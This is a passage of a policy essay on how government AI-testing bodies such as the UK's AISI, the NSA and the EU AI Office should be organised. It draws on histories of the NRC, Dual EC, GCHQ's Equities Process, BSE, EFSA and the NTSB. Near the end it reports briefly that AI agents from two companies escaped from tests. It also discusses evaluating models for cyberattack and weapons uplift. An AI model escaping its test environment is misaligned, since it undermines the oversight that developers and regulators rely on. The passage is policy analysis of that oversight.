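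The critics may have been wrong about the engineering. When the Idaho site began similar tests on a small working reactor in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the cautious calculations had predicted. The AEC was still wrong to treat an open question as settled, whether or not every emergency system would have worked.

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and gave its research and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Mission conflict was only one reason for the change. The Senate's Committee on Government Operations intended the bill both to bring together scattered energy research and to strengthen nuclear regulation. It was writing soon after the 1973 oil embargo, when energy research was urgent for Congress.

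Congress also gave the new regulator, the NRC, its own research office. Under *42 USC 5845*, the office's director recommends the research the NRC needs for licensing and other regulation, and can report directly to the commissioners. Other federal agencies must supply research services when the NRC asks and pays for them, and must give it information and access to their facilities to help it gain the expertise it needs.

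The NRC could choose its own research questions and pay the existing national laboratories to answer them, which the AEC's regulators had struggled to do. It did not need to build a second set of laboratories. The split therefore separated regulation from the promotion of nuclear power but kept regulation and research together. This example supports letting an AI adviser keep its research role, although some people cite the AEC as a reason to take research away.

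After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC despite the separation. Many of its staff had come from the AEC. In 1977 Congress had also told the NRC to plan the development of better safety systems for power stations, according to the U.S. Code (2016). The goal was reasonable, but a regulator that helps design a safety system may later have to judge its own work.

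### The NSA and a weakened standard

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two conflicting missions. Its signals intelligence staff intercept and read foreign communications, and its defensive staff protect American ones. Both study the same software and codes, so the defenders may want to fix a flaw that the interceptors want to use.

The most notorious case involves Dual EC DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. NIST, the standards agency, included it in a 2006 standard. The NSA had promoted the method and supplied two fixed values it relied on. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone who had that number and saw a short stretch of the generator's output could predict the rest and work out the keys.

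In September 2013 The New York Times reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The NSA has not publicly admitted this. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard.

NIST was already separate from the NSA and had no spying mission, but that had not protected its standard. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which employed far more cryptographers, and NIST had deferred to them. NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The committee consulted a panel of experts that included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of one of the most widely used encryption methods. Its July 2014 report recommended that NIST build up its own cryptographic expertise. NIST could still take the NSA's advice, but it had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

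NIST later chose a new generation of encryption methods through a public competition, in which cryptographers around the world tried to break one another's proposals. It published the first finished standards in 2024. The competition let NIST use the expertise of many people with different interests, though it still needed staff who could judge the entries.

In December 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed after the leaks recommended instead making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also wanted different people to head the NSA and Cyber Command, the military organisation for cyber operations. The group thought companies and the public would trust defenders more if they did not work for an intelligence agency.

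Obama kept the joint leadership, and in 2016 the NSA announced that it would merge its defensive and intelligence directorates. Its leaders argued that attackers and defenders needed the same knowledge of networks and would work better if they shared it. In 2019 the agency again set up a separate cybersecurity directorate, but it still reported to the NSA director. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that this one person was in charge of American cyber offence, cyber defence and signals intelligence.

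The NSA's reorganisations suggest that neither arrangement was obviously better. The merger may have helped staff share technical knowledge, but it left defence without its own leader. The later directorate gave defence a leader again but didn't settle which mission should take priority when defence and intelligence disagreed.

### Why Britain kept cyber defence inside GCHQ

Despite the Dual EC affair, Britain set up its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 inside GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC advises companies and the public on security and helps them deal with serious attacks. France and Germany keep their national cyber defence agencies outside their intelligence services.

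The main argument for the British choice was that GCHQ already had the necessary people and information. An expert who knows how to break into a network is well qualified to advise on protecting one. GCHQ also learns about foreign attackers by spying on them, and a centre inside the agency can turn that knowledge into warnings without negotiating access to it. A separate body would have had to recruit from the same small group, which would probably have left both organisations short of staff.

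The drawback is that a company reporting a weakness to the NCSC is also reporting it to an intelligence agency. In 2018, GCHQ tried to limit this problem by publishing its Equities Process, which sets out how it decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. The process starts from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each case first. If they can't agree to disclose the flaw, the case goes to a board that can include other departments and usually has a chair from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive heads the committee that oversees the process.

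The board weighs whether anyone can fix the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence, and how much harm it could do if someone else found it. For example, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole its method and published it in 2017. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many organisations had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack that followed disrupted hospitals across England.

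GCHQ's process has led to at least some important disclosures. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malicious software spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Although the rules are public, outsiders can't tell how many equally serious flaws GCHQ has kept to itself, because the individual decisions are mostly secret.

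The British design makes defence, the weaker mission, harder to ignore than it was under the NSA's arrangements at the time of Dual EC. Defence has a public organisation, the NCSC, with a well-known chief executive, and it holds the chair of the committee that oversees disclosure. A future director of GCHQ could still undermine these arrangements, but would find it difficult to do so without the NCSC's leaders noticing, and those leaders regularly speak in public, unlike the defensive staff of most intelligence agencies.

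### The NSA as judge and user of AI

The NSA's two missions now affect how the US government tests AI. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

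The director must consult the president's science adviser, the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, before making this decision. NIST, which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a consulting role in designing the overall system, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult about individual models.

The NSA also uses the models it evaluates. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has been experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. It has also tried the model on Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s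 Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*).

About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June to help it use Mythos. Tom's Hardware repeats a Financial Times report that the work was for offensive operations, but Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treats offensive use as unconfirmed. Either way, the NSA depends on a company whose products it assesses.

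This could bias the NSA's judgement in either direction. If the agency wanted a powerful hacking tool for itself, it would have a reason to call a model dangerous, since that would delay the model's release to everyone else. It would also have a reason to be lenient if it wanted the company's cooperation. The two pressures might cancel out, but nobody outside the government could tell, because the benchmark is secret.

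The conflict is sharpest over encryption. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind common encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Officials feared that China might steal the results. But the NSA's job also includes reading encrypted messages, so it could benefit if fewer people knew about a weakness.

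The agency's defensive mission appears to have had some influence here. VandeHei reports that the NSA warned the public to upgrade its encryption sooner than even the companies had expected, and published guidance on how to do so. An agency that cared only about reading messages would have kept quiet. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for the pause.

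### Secrecy, skills and speed

Defenders of the NSA's role mainly cite its skills. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to attack the best models in tests and to deal with an encryption crisis. In a June letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and critical for dealing with weaknesses in leading models. This is a strong argument, since the Commerce Department's testing centre is tiny compared with the NSA, which has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters.

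The government can reasonably keep part of this work secret. If it published its hardest hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Some tests may also reveal what American spies know about foreign networks. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't obviously justify hiding the threshold, the procedure or the reasons for a decision.

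Speed matters because the government has at most 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90, but Trump refused to sign it, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. An agency that already has cleared staff and secure computers can spend those 30 days testing. A new civilian body would presumably spend much of its first year getting security clearances.

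Critics mostly object that outsiders can't check what the NSA does. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA can designate a model even if its developer declines to join the program. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the order never defines a "trusted partner", so the government and a few favoured companies could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely.

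The detailed framework is secret too. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised it in August but had not released it a month later. By then the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing federal agencies over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had a direct interest in the second question, having temporarily lost access to new American models in September.

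VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, the NSA's influence goes well beyond the voluntary testing in the order. VandeHei still regards the government's handling of the encryption problem as "smart, proactive thinking", though someone who agrees could still want to know what the rules are.

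A proposal in Tech Policy Press would meet part of the objection. The government would keep the technical details of its tests secret but publish which kinds of ability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the director decides. GCHQ's Equities Process shows that an intelligence agency can publish such rules without revealing its methods. Publishing the rules would not show whether the NSA applied them fairly, so someone with a security clearance and no stake in using the models would still have to review its decisions.

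Budd suggested that the Commerce Department's centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish research where possible, after reports that the White House had told it to stop. This would give the government something like two advocates, one concerned mainly with intelligence and security and the other with helping researchers and companies understand the risks. But NIST's experience with Dual EC suggests that a small civilian body will defer to the NSA unless it has enough experts to disagree. On its current budget, the centre would be in much the same position as NIST's cryptographers in 2006.

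### AISI's ties to defence and intelligence

AISI uses some of the same expertise as the NSA but is not part of an intelligence agency. When ministers renamed it, they also announced a partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. Staff who test whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent need advice from nerve agent experts, few of whom work in universities. For cyberattacks, AISI can draw on the NCSC and, through it, GCHQ.

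Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with Dstl. She saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. These models can have security flaws and reveal sensitive training data, and she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to their approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluations that were independent of the companies as well.

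Khlaaf's worry is plausible because Dstl works for the armed forces, which want technology to be useful as well as safe. Dstl's experts may come under pressure to find a promising system acceptable. But Khlaaf raised the worry on the day of the announcement, about something that might happen. AISI finds gaps in every model's safeguards, which one would not expect from a body trying to clear models for military use.

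AISI also has less to gain from a working attack than the NSA does, because it doesn't intercept communications or attack foreign networks. Such an attack is useful to it mainly as evidence of danger. If an AI model found an unknown flaw in widely used software during one of AISI's tests, AISI would normally want the maker to fix it, while its partner GCHQ might want to keep it secret. Ministers could avoid a private argument between the two by sending such flaws through the Equities Process and giving AISI a seat on the board.

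AI adoption is more likely than espionage to create a conflict like the AEC's. If ministers merged AISI with its neighbour, the AI Taskforce, AISI's leaders would be responsible both for getting hospitals and departments to use AI quickly and for telling ministers when a model was unsafe to use. They could count the hospitals that had adopted AI much more easily than the accidents that a warning had prevented.

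## Separating those who assess from those who decide

If ministers did give one organisation the job of both promoting AI and warning about it, they could still protect the warnings by having different people produce them. Those who judge how dangerous a model is would then not decide what to do about it. Governments have argued about this arrangement for decades in chemicals, food and transport. *Risk assessment* means working out what harm could happen and how likely it is, for example by finding out whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. *Risk management* means choosing what to do, such as whether to ask the chatbot's developer to delay its release, and also depends on cost, politics and what is practical.

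### The Red Book

The best-known statement of the distinction is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after disputes over whether American agencies had good scientific grounds for restricting saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Some critics wanted to take risk assessment away from the regulators. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, proposed a separate science panel.

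The committee agreed with the critics that regulators should keep the two tasks distinct in their thinking. An agency should set out the scientific findings in writing and explain separately how cost and politics affected its choice of rule. But the committee advised against moving risk assessment to another organisation. It thought the main problem was a shortage of knowledge about the hazards, which reorganisation would not fix. A separate body would also have its own priorities, so it would be slower to produce the reports that regulators needed. Separation would make it harder for assessors and regulators to talk to each other while they work, which they need to do. The committee had compared several agencies with different degrees of separation and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another".

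Risk assessment also involves choices that the evidence can't settle. Suppose that 20 per cent of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and that people take in 0.1 units. If risk rises in proportion to the dose, the risk to a person is

0.2 × (0.1 / 100) = 0.0002

or 200 cases in a million people. If it rises with the square of the dose, the risk is

0.2 × (0.1 / 100)² = 0.0000002

or one case in five million. The rats can't show which formula is right, and the choice changes the answer a thousandfold. An assessor who wanted a strict rule could pick the first formula, and would be able to do so in any organisation. The committee therefore wanted all federal agencies to follow common guidelines, written in advance, on which assumption to use when the data ran out. It also wanted independent scientists to review major assessments.

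AISI has to make similar choices. If a model completes 28 of the 32 steps in the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, someone has to decide whether that counts as being able to carry out the attack. Writing the rule before the test makes it harder to tailor the rule to a preferred conclusion.

Two later studies brought assessment and decision-making closer together. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the description of a risk should start from the decision to be made. It also called for the people affected to take part, because describing a risk involves value judgements as well as measurements. For instance, a factory's neighbours may care about asthma when the experts have studied only cancer.

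The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) rejected a common reading of the Red Book, that assessors should be shielded from the decisions their work would inform. The committee wanted officials to start by asking what they could do about a substance, instead of the usual question of how dangerous it was, and then have assessors compare the options. Managers would help set the questions but have no influence over the answers. The committee was motivated partly by delays, as some major assessments were taking more than ten years. The National Academies gave the example of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent whose assessment had been under way since the 1980s.

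For AISI, this would mean finding out, before it designs a test, what ministers could realistically do. If the choice is between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it only to security companies, ministers would need to know how much more damage criminals could do with the model than without it. A score for the model's overall hacking ability would not help much.

### BSE and the farm ministry

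Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets first identified in cattle in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. For years ministers told the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, and 178 people in Britain have since died of the human form.

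The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000, did not think this was a mission conflict like the Atomic Energy Commission's, although it resembles one. It found that the ministry had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense and that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. They were so anxious to prevent a panic that they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance, and this was a mistake.

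The inquiry was more critical of how the government used scientific advice. In early 1988, officials proposed slaughtering the sick cattle and compensating the farmers. The minister hesitated, and the government set up a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood. None of its four members was a specialist in this kind of disease. At their first meeting, in June, they recommended slaughter, which began in August. The inquiry thought the government could sometimes have decided faster and better without waiting for outside experts.

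Southwood's report concluded in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". For years afterwards, officials and ministers quoted the conclusion as established fact and left out the warning. The working party had also mixed risk assessment with risk management. Southwood later said that its members had considered recommending a ban on cattle offal in all human food, but expected the ministry to reject it, so they advised keeping offal out of baby food only. The government announced a wider ban a few months later, which showed that they had misjudged what ministers would accept and made their report less cautious as a result.

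In *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone take a harsher view than Phillips, arguing that the ministry's commercial concerns shaped the advice from the start, including who gave it and what they were asked. The offal episode gives their argument some support. If advisers censor themselves to suit a ministry, an inquiry could find that nobody deliberately sided with farmers, even though farmers benefited.

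Phillips recommended that advisory committees set out the options and their risks, and leave the choice to ministers when it depended on matters outside the committees' expertise. Departments also needed enough expertise to understand and evaluate the committees' advice. This is an argument against separating assessment from decision-making so completely that scientists do all the assessing and the people who decide know no science.

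The government opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, before the BSE inquiry had reported. The agency's board meets in public, and it has a legal right to publish its advice to ministers. It took over food safety from the farm ministry, which the government abolished the following year. But the agency both assessed risks and managed them, and its inspectors enforced the rules in slaughterhouses. Britain's main response to BSE therefore separated consumer protection from the promotion of farming, but kept risk assessment and risk management together.

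### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Union drew a different lesson from BSE. In 2002 it set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from food, pesticides and animal feed but has no power to ban anything. The European Commission and the member states make the decisions. EFSA runs no laboratories, and its staff and panels of outside scientists rely on published research and on studies that companies must submit to get a product approved.

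Some evidence suggests that the public trusts bodies of this kind more than governments. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 64 per cent of people in the EU said they trusted national and European food safety agencies to inform them about food risks, compared with 47 per cent for national governments. But the question grouped EFSA with national agencies, some of which also manage risks, so the gap may have more to do with the agencies' distance from politicians than with the separation of assessment from management.

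Separation did not protect EFSA from suspicions of industry influence. In 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to take a job with a research body funded by food companies, and the EU's auditors criticised how it handled conflicts of interest. A bigger dispute followed in 2015, when EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, months after a World Health Organization agency had classed it as a probable cause. EFSA had used unpublished company studies that outsiders couldn't check. More than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate and have public authorities commission the studies. The EU responded with a law, in force since 2021, that requires EFSA to publish most of the studies it receives. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder for them to hide unwelcome results.

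EFSA's advice has clearly been relevant to some decisions. In May 2021 it said it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring used in sweets, safe to eat, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned the additive from food in January 2022. British scientific advisers reviewed the evidence and disagreed, and Britain still allows the additive. The two sides differed largely over what to conclude when the data are incomplete, the kind of choice the Red Book recommended that agencies settle in advance.

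EFSA's assessments have mattered much less on genetically modified crops. It repeatedly found particular crops as safe as conventional ones, but member states often failed to agree on whether to approve them. Many governments objected for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as the effect on traditional farming. Since 2015, EU law has let a country ban the growing of an approved crop without disputing EFSA's findings. This arrangement is fairly honest, because a government that dislikes a crop for economic reasons no longer has to pretend the crop is dangerous. However, years of careful assessment may have little effect on what farmers plant.

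### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It has its own laboratories, where engineers examine broken metal and read flight recorders, but it can't set rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has those powers for air safety.

Congress created the board in 1967 and put it inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The pilots managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door's locking system and to the floor. The FAA let the manufacturer arrange a voluntary fix to the door instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 failed in the same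 way near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records wrongly listed that aircraft as modified.

Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, and the NTSB left the department in April 1975. Congress reasoned in the Act that investigators might have to criticise the government's own rules and officials, and that no agency could do that properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others. This is a stronger argument for separation than any in the Red Book, but it applies to assessments that review the government's earlier decisions. An NTSB investigator often has to judge whether a decision by the regulator helped to cause the accident, whereas an official assessing a new chemical usually has no earlier decision to defend.

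Independence alone would not have saved the Turkish aircraft. The board gave the right advice about the door in 1972, while it was still part of the department, but the FAA did not make that advice compulsory. The modern system makes advice harder to ignore. The NTSB publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says that recipients have acted acceptably on over 80 per cent of them.

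That figure is impressive for a body with about 400 staff, but the board itself decides what counts towards it, and a new label counts as much as a new braking system. Expensive changes can take decades. The NTSB spent years calling for automatic systems to stop trains before they collided. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

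The NTSB can also issue subpoenas, so a company can't lawfully refuse to hand over wreckage, records or data. Yet most investigations depend on cooperation. The airline, the manufacturer and others become "parties" to the investigation and lend it their engineers, who know the aircraft better than anyone at the board. These engineers help gather the facts, but the board's staff do the analysis. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and nobody can use the board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

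Under this arrangement, a manufacturer's engineers may steer an investigation away from the manufacturer's own mistakes. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned about this in a review of the NTSB published around 2000, and wanted the board to make more use of outside experts with no stake in the result. But the arrangement shows that a body can have a legal right to evidence and still get willing help from the companies it investigates.

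### The EU AI Office's double role

The Commission's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the AI Act, whereas the EU's food authority has no enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model itself, through the developer's ordinary interface or by getting access to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

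The Act tries to keep some of the assessment independent through a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must have no ties to AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. The office can then open an evaluation and appoint panel members to carry it out. This resembles the Red Book's preferred solution, in which independent scientists check an assessor who stays inside the regulator. The Commission would also find a published alert awkward to ignore. But the Commission chooses the experts and decides whether to act on their findings. The panel can question the office's judgement, but it can't easily produce a rival assessment because it has no laboratory or permanent research staff.

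Legal power does give the office firmer access to models than AISI has. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, contrasted the office's legal guarantees of access with the voluntary promises that other governments relied on. It added that questioning a model through its ordinary interface might not be enough for a thorough evaluation, which is presumably why the Act mentions source code.

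But a company that shows the office a weakness in its model is showing it to the body that could fine it. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, said this double role could make it hard for the office to win companies' trust. It suggested that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. It also noted that the office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit more than 100 days after its launch, whereas the British taskforce had recruited several prominent researchers and published its first progress report within 81 days. The delay is weak evidence against combining the roles, because the Commission had given the office its safety-institute duties as an afterthought, and pay and slow recruitment could explain the delay just as well.

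Several large AI companies have cooperated with the office. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed its code of practice, which sets out a way of complying with the Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing a code is very different from telling a regulator about an embarrassing flaw, though. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so nobody knows yet whether companies will disclose such flaws.

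### Should AISI have binding powers?

British politicians and researchers are now arguing about whether AISI should have legal powers too. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that speakers at an event in Parliament in September wanted licences for advanced AI and an Act of Parliament setting out AISI's role. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British law on AI safety. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would let AISI see new models before release, report accidents, or act when AISI's assessment differed from their own.

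Ministers have become more open to new law. In ITPro's *Reports*, an August 2026 news article, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed the right way to keep the public safe. A month later, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

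In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it more mildly, as helping the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI happened and prevent them from recurring. The two accounts are compatible, because the details would come later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. Even on Smith's reading, the powers would belong to the government, so AISI could do the testing and remain an adviser.

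Under the Red Book's distinction, a right to demand models, documents and accident reports is a tool for assessing risk, while a right to set rules or stop a release is a tool for managing it. The committee listed access, incident reporting and the power to halt a model as separate gaps, and Parliament could grant one of these powers without the others, or give them to different bodies. The committee also thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

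Supporters say that legal powers would secure access. The NTSB's record supports this, since no airline can keep a flight recorder from it, and EFSA gets its studies because a company that submits nothing can't sell its product. But American airlines are subject to American law, and few companies would give up the EU market. Britain has less leverage over the leading AI developers, most of which are in the United States and China. A company that disliked British demands could release its model in Britain late, or not at all.

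Smith argues that regulation is already having this effect. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no general AI law at the time, so its 7 per cent must have had other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities. The EU's stricter rules might account for the other four percentage points. That is a real but modest drawback, and a duty to show AISI a model before its release might cause more or less delay than the EU's rules.

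A British law would also do little to counter pressure from another government, such as the White House's request that cut off AISI's access in September 2026. If the companies had been under a legal duty in Britain, they would have had to choose which government to obey, and most would probably have chosen their own.

Opponents say that legal powers to compel companies would end candid cooperation. Their best evidence is what AISI gets now, such as Anthropic's unprotected models and frequent conversations with its staff. A law could make a company hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make its engineers mention their worries. EFSA had a similar problem with glyphosate. Companies supplied what the law required, and the EU later had to change the law so that they couldn't choose which studies to mention.

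The NTSB's experience suggests that candour depends less on whether a body can demand evidence than on how that evidence can be used. The board can force manufacturers to help its investigators, but they do so willingly, partly because it can't punish them and its conclusions can't be used against them in court. They also want to know why their aircraft crashed, as AI companies presumably want to know how someone got past their safeguards. If AISI could fine a company for the flaws it found, the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what its engineers told the testers. They would have much less reason to do so if AISI had a right to see models and could penalise companies only for refusing access.

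Although AISI itself lacks powers, another British body could penalise companies for the kind of failure AISI studies. According to ITPro, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 after their AI agents escaped from tests. Both companies have nevertheless kept working with AISI. CFG said in 2024 that binding rules could damage AISI's relationships with companies, but thought they might equally support its work by stopping companies from going back on their voluntary commitments.

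The NTSB's history also gives a reason not to let AISI approve models. Suppose AISI approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital. AISI would be the body best qualified to investigate, but it might have to conclude that its own tests had missed the danger. Congress took the NTSB out of the transport department to avoid putting investigators in that position.

Keeping AISI out of such decisions works only if somebody else can make them. The FAA can ground an aircraft after an NTSB report, and the Commission can ban an additive after one from EFSA. But the Commons committee found that Britain lacked powers to restrict or halt the release of an AI model. If AISI concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release, ministers could ask the developer to hold it back, but the developer could refuse.

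## Independence from ministers and from AI companies

Companies can ignore AISI's warnings, so those warnings have to persuade people. People are more likely to believe them if nobody with a stake in the answer helped to write them. *Independence* is the ability to choose questions, reach findings and report them without interference from anyone with such a stake. Ministers and companies both have one, because bad news about AI may embarrass the government or delay a product.

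Independence has at least five parts:

1. Appointment and dismissal: who hires the body's leaders and can remove them.
2. Money: who pays, and how easily they can stop.
3. Questions: who decides what the staff study.
4. Publication: who decides what outsiders may read.
5. Access: who controls the thing under study.

Independence and access to unreleased models don't always go together. A professor with tenure can choose almost any question about AI and publish the answer, but may never see an unreleased model. AISI's testers see unreleased models, but they work for a prime minister who can move the institute to another department.

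### The battery additive

A well-known American dispute over a government laboratory's independence was about a car battery additive. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to revive worn-out lead-acid batteries. It was mostly sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, two cheap salts. The National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department laboratory that did physics research and tested products for other agencies, had studied battery additives for decades without finding one that worked. When the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office asked about AD-X2, the bureau's staff compared treated batteries with untreated ones and found no useful difference.

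Ritchie complained that the bureau had not followed the instructions. AD-X2 had many satisfied customers, and several senators took up the case. A Senate committee's consultant thought separate tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed the powder had some effect. In February 1953 the Post Office nevertheless issued a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

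President Eisenhower's new administration had taken office a month earlier. Its commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had the order suspended and forced out the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin. Weeks told senators that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place". That was a poor argument, because customers could not tell whether the powder had helped. A neglected battery often improves after a long, slow charge even without it.

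Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the bureau's staff were reportedly ready to resign. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and permanently in August. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

Weeks also asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of eminent scientists that advises the government, to review the tests. Its committee, under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries, reported that autumn that the bureau's work on batteries was excellent and that AD-X2 was without merit. The finding cleared the bureau but had little effect on Ritchie. The Post Office never restored its order, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case in 1956.

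A second committee, chaired by Bell Labs president Mervin Kelly, examined the bureau as a whole. The bureau had helped to develop the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell close to its target, and later worked on guided missiles. By 1953 most of its money came from the armed forces, and its basic research had not kept up. The committee recommended that the weapons work move to the Defense Department and that the bureau rebuild its basic research. Four divisions, with about 2,000 people, left the bureau that autumn.

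This fits Kelly's belief, from his time at Bell Labs, that basic research needs protection from development work. But the weapons work had played no part in Astin's dismissal. The product testing that had led to the dismissal stayed at the bureau, alongside the research.

The bureau's research helped save Astin's job. No law prevented a president from removing the director, but the bureau had been doing respected science for half a century, and many outside scientists were willing to defend its work. Its tests were also easy to check, since anyone could buy a battery and a packet of powder. AI testers are in a weaker position on both counts, because the institutes are only three years old and few outside scientists could repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released.

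### The American centre in 2026

Congress renamed the bureau NIST in 1988. It is still part of the Commerce Department and now houses the American AI centre.

In April 2026 officials hired a new director for the centre, then called CAISI, and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The centre had so few staff that they could hardly have threatened the kind of mass resignation that helped Astin.

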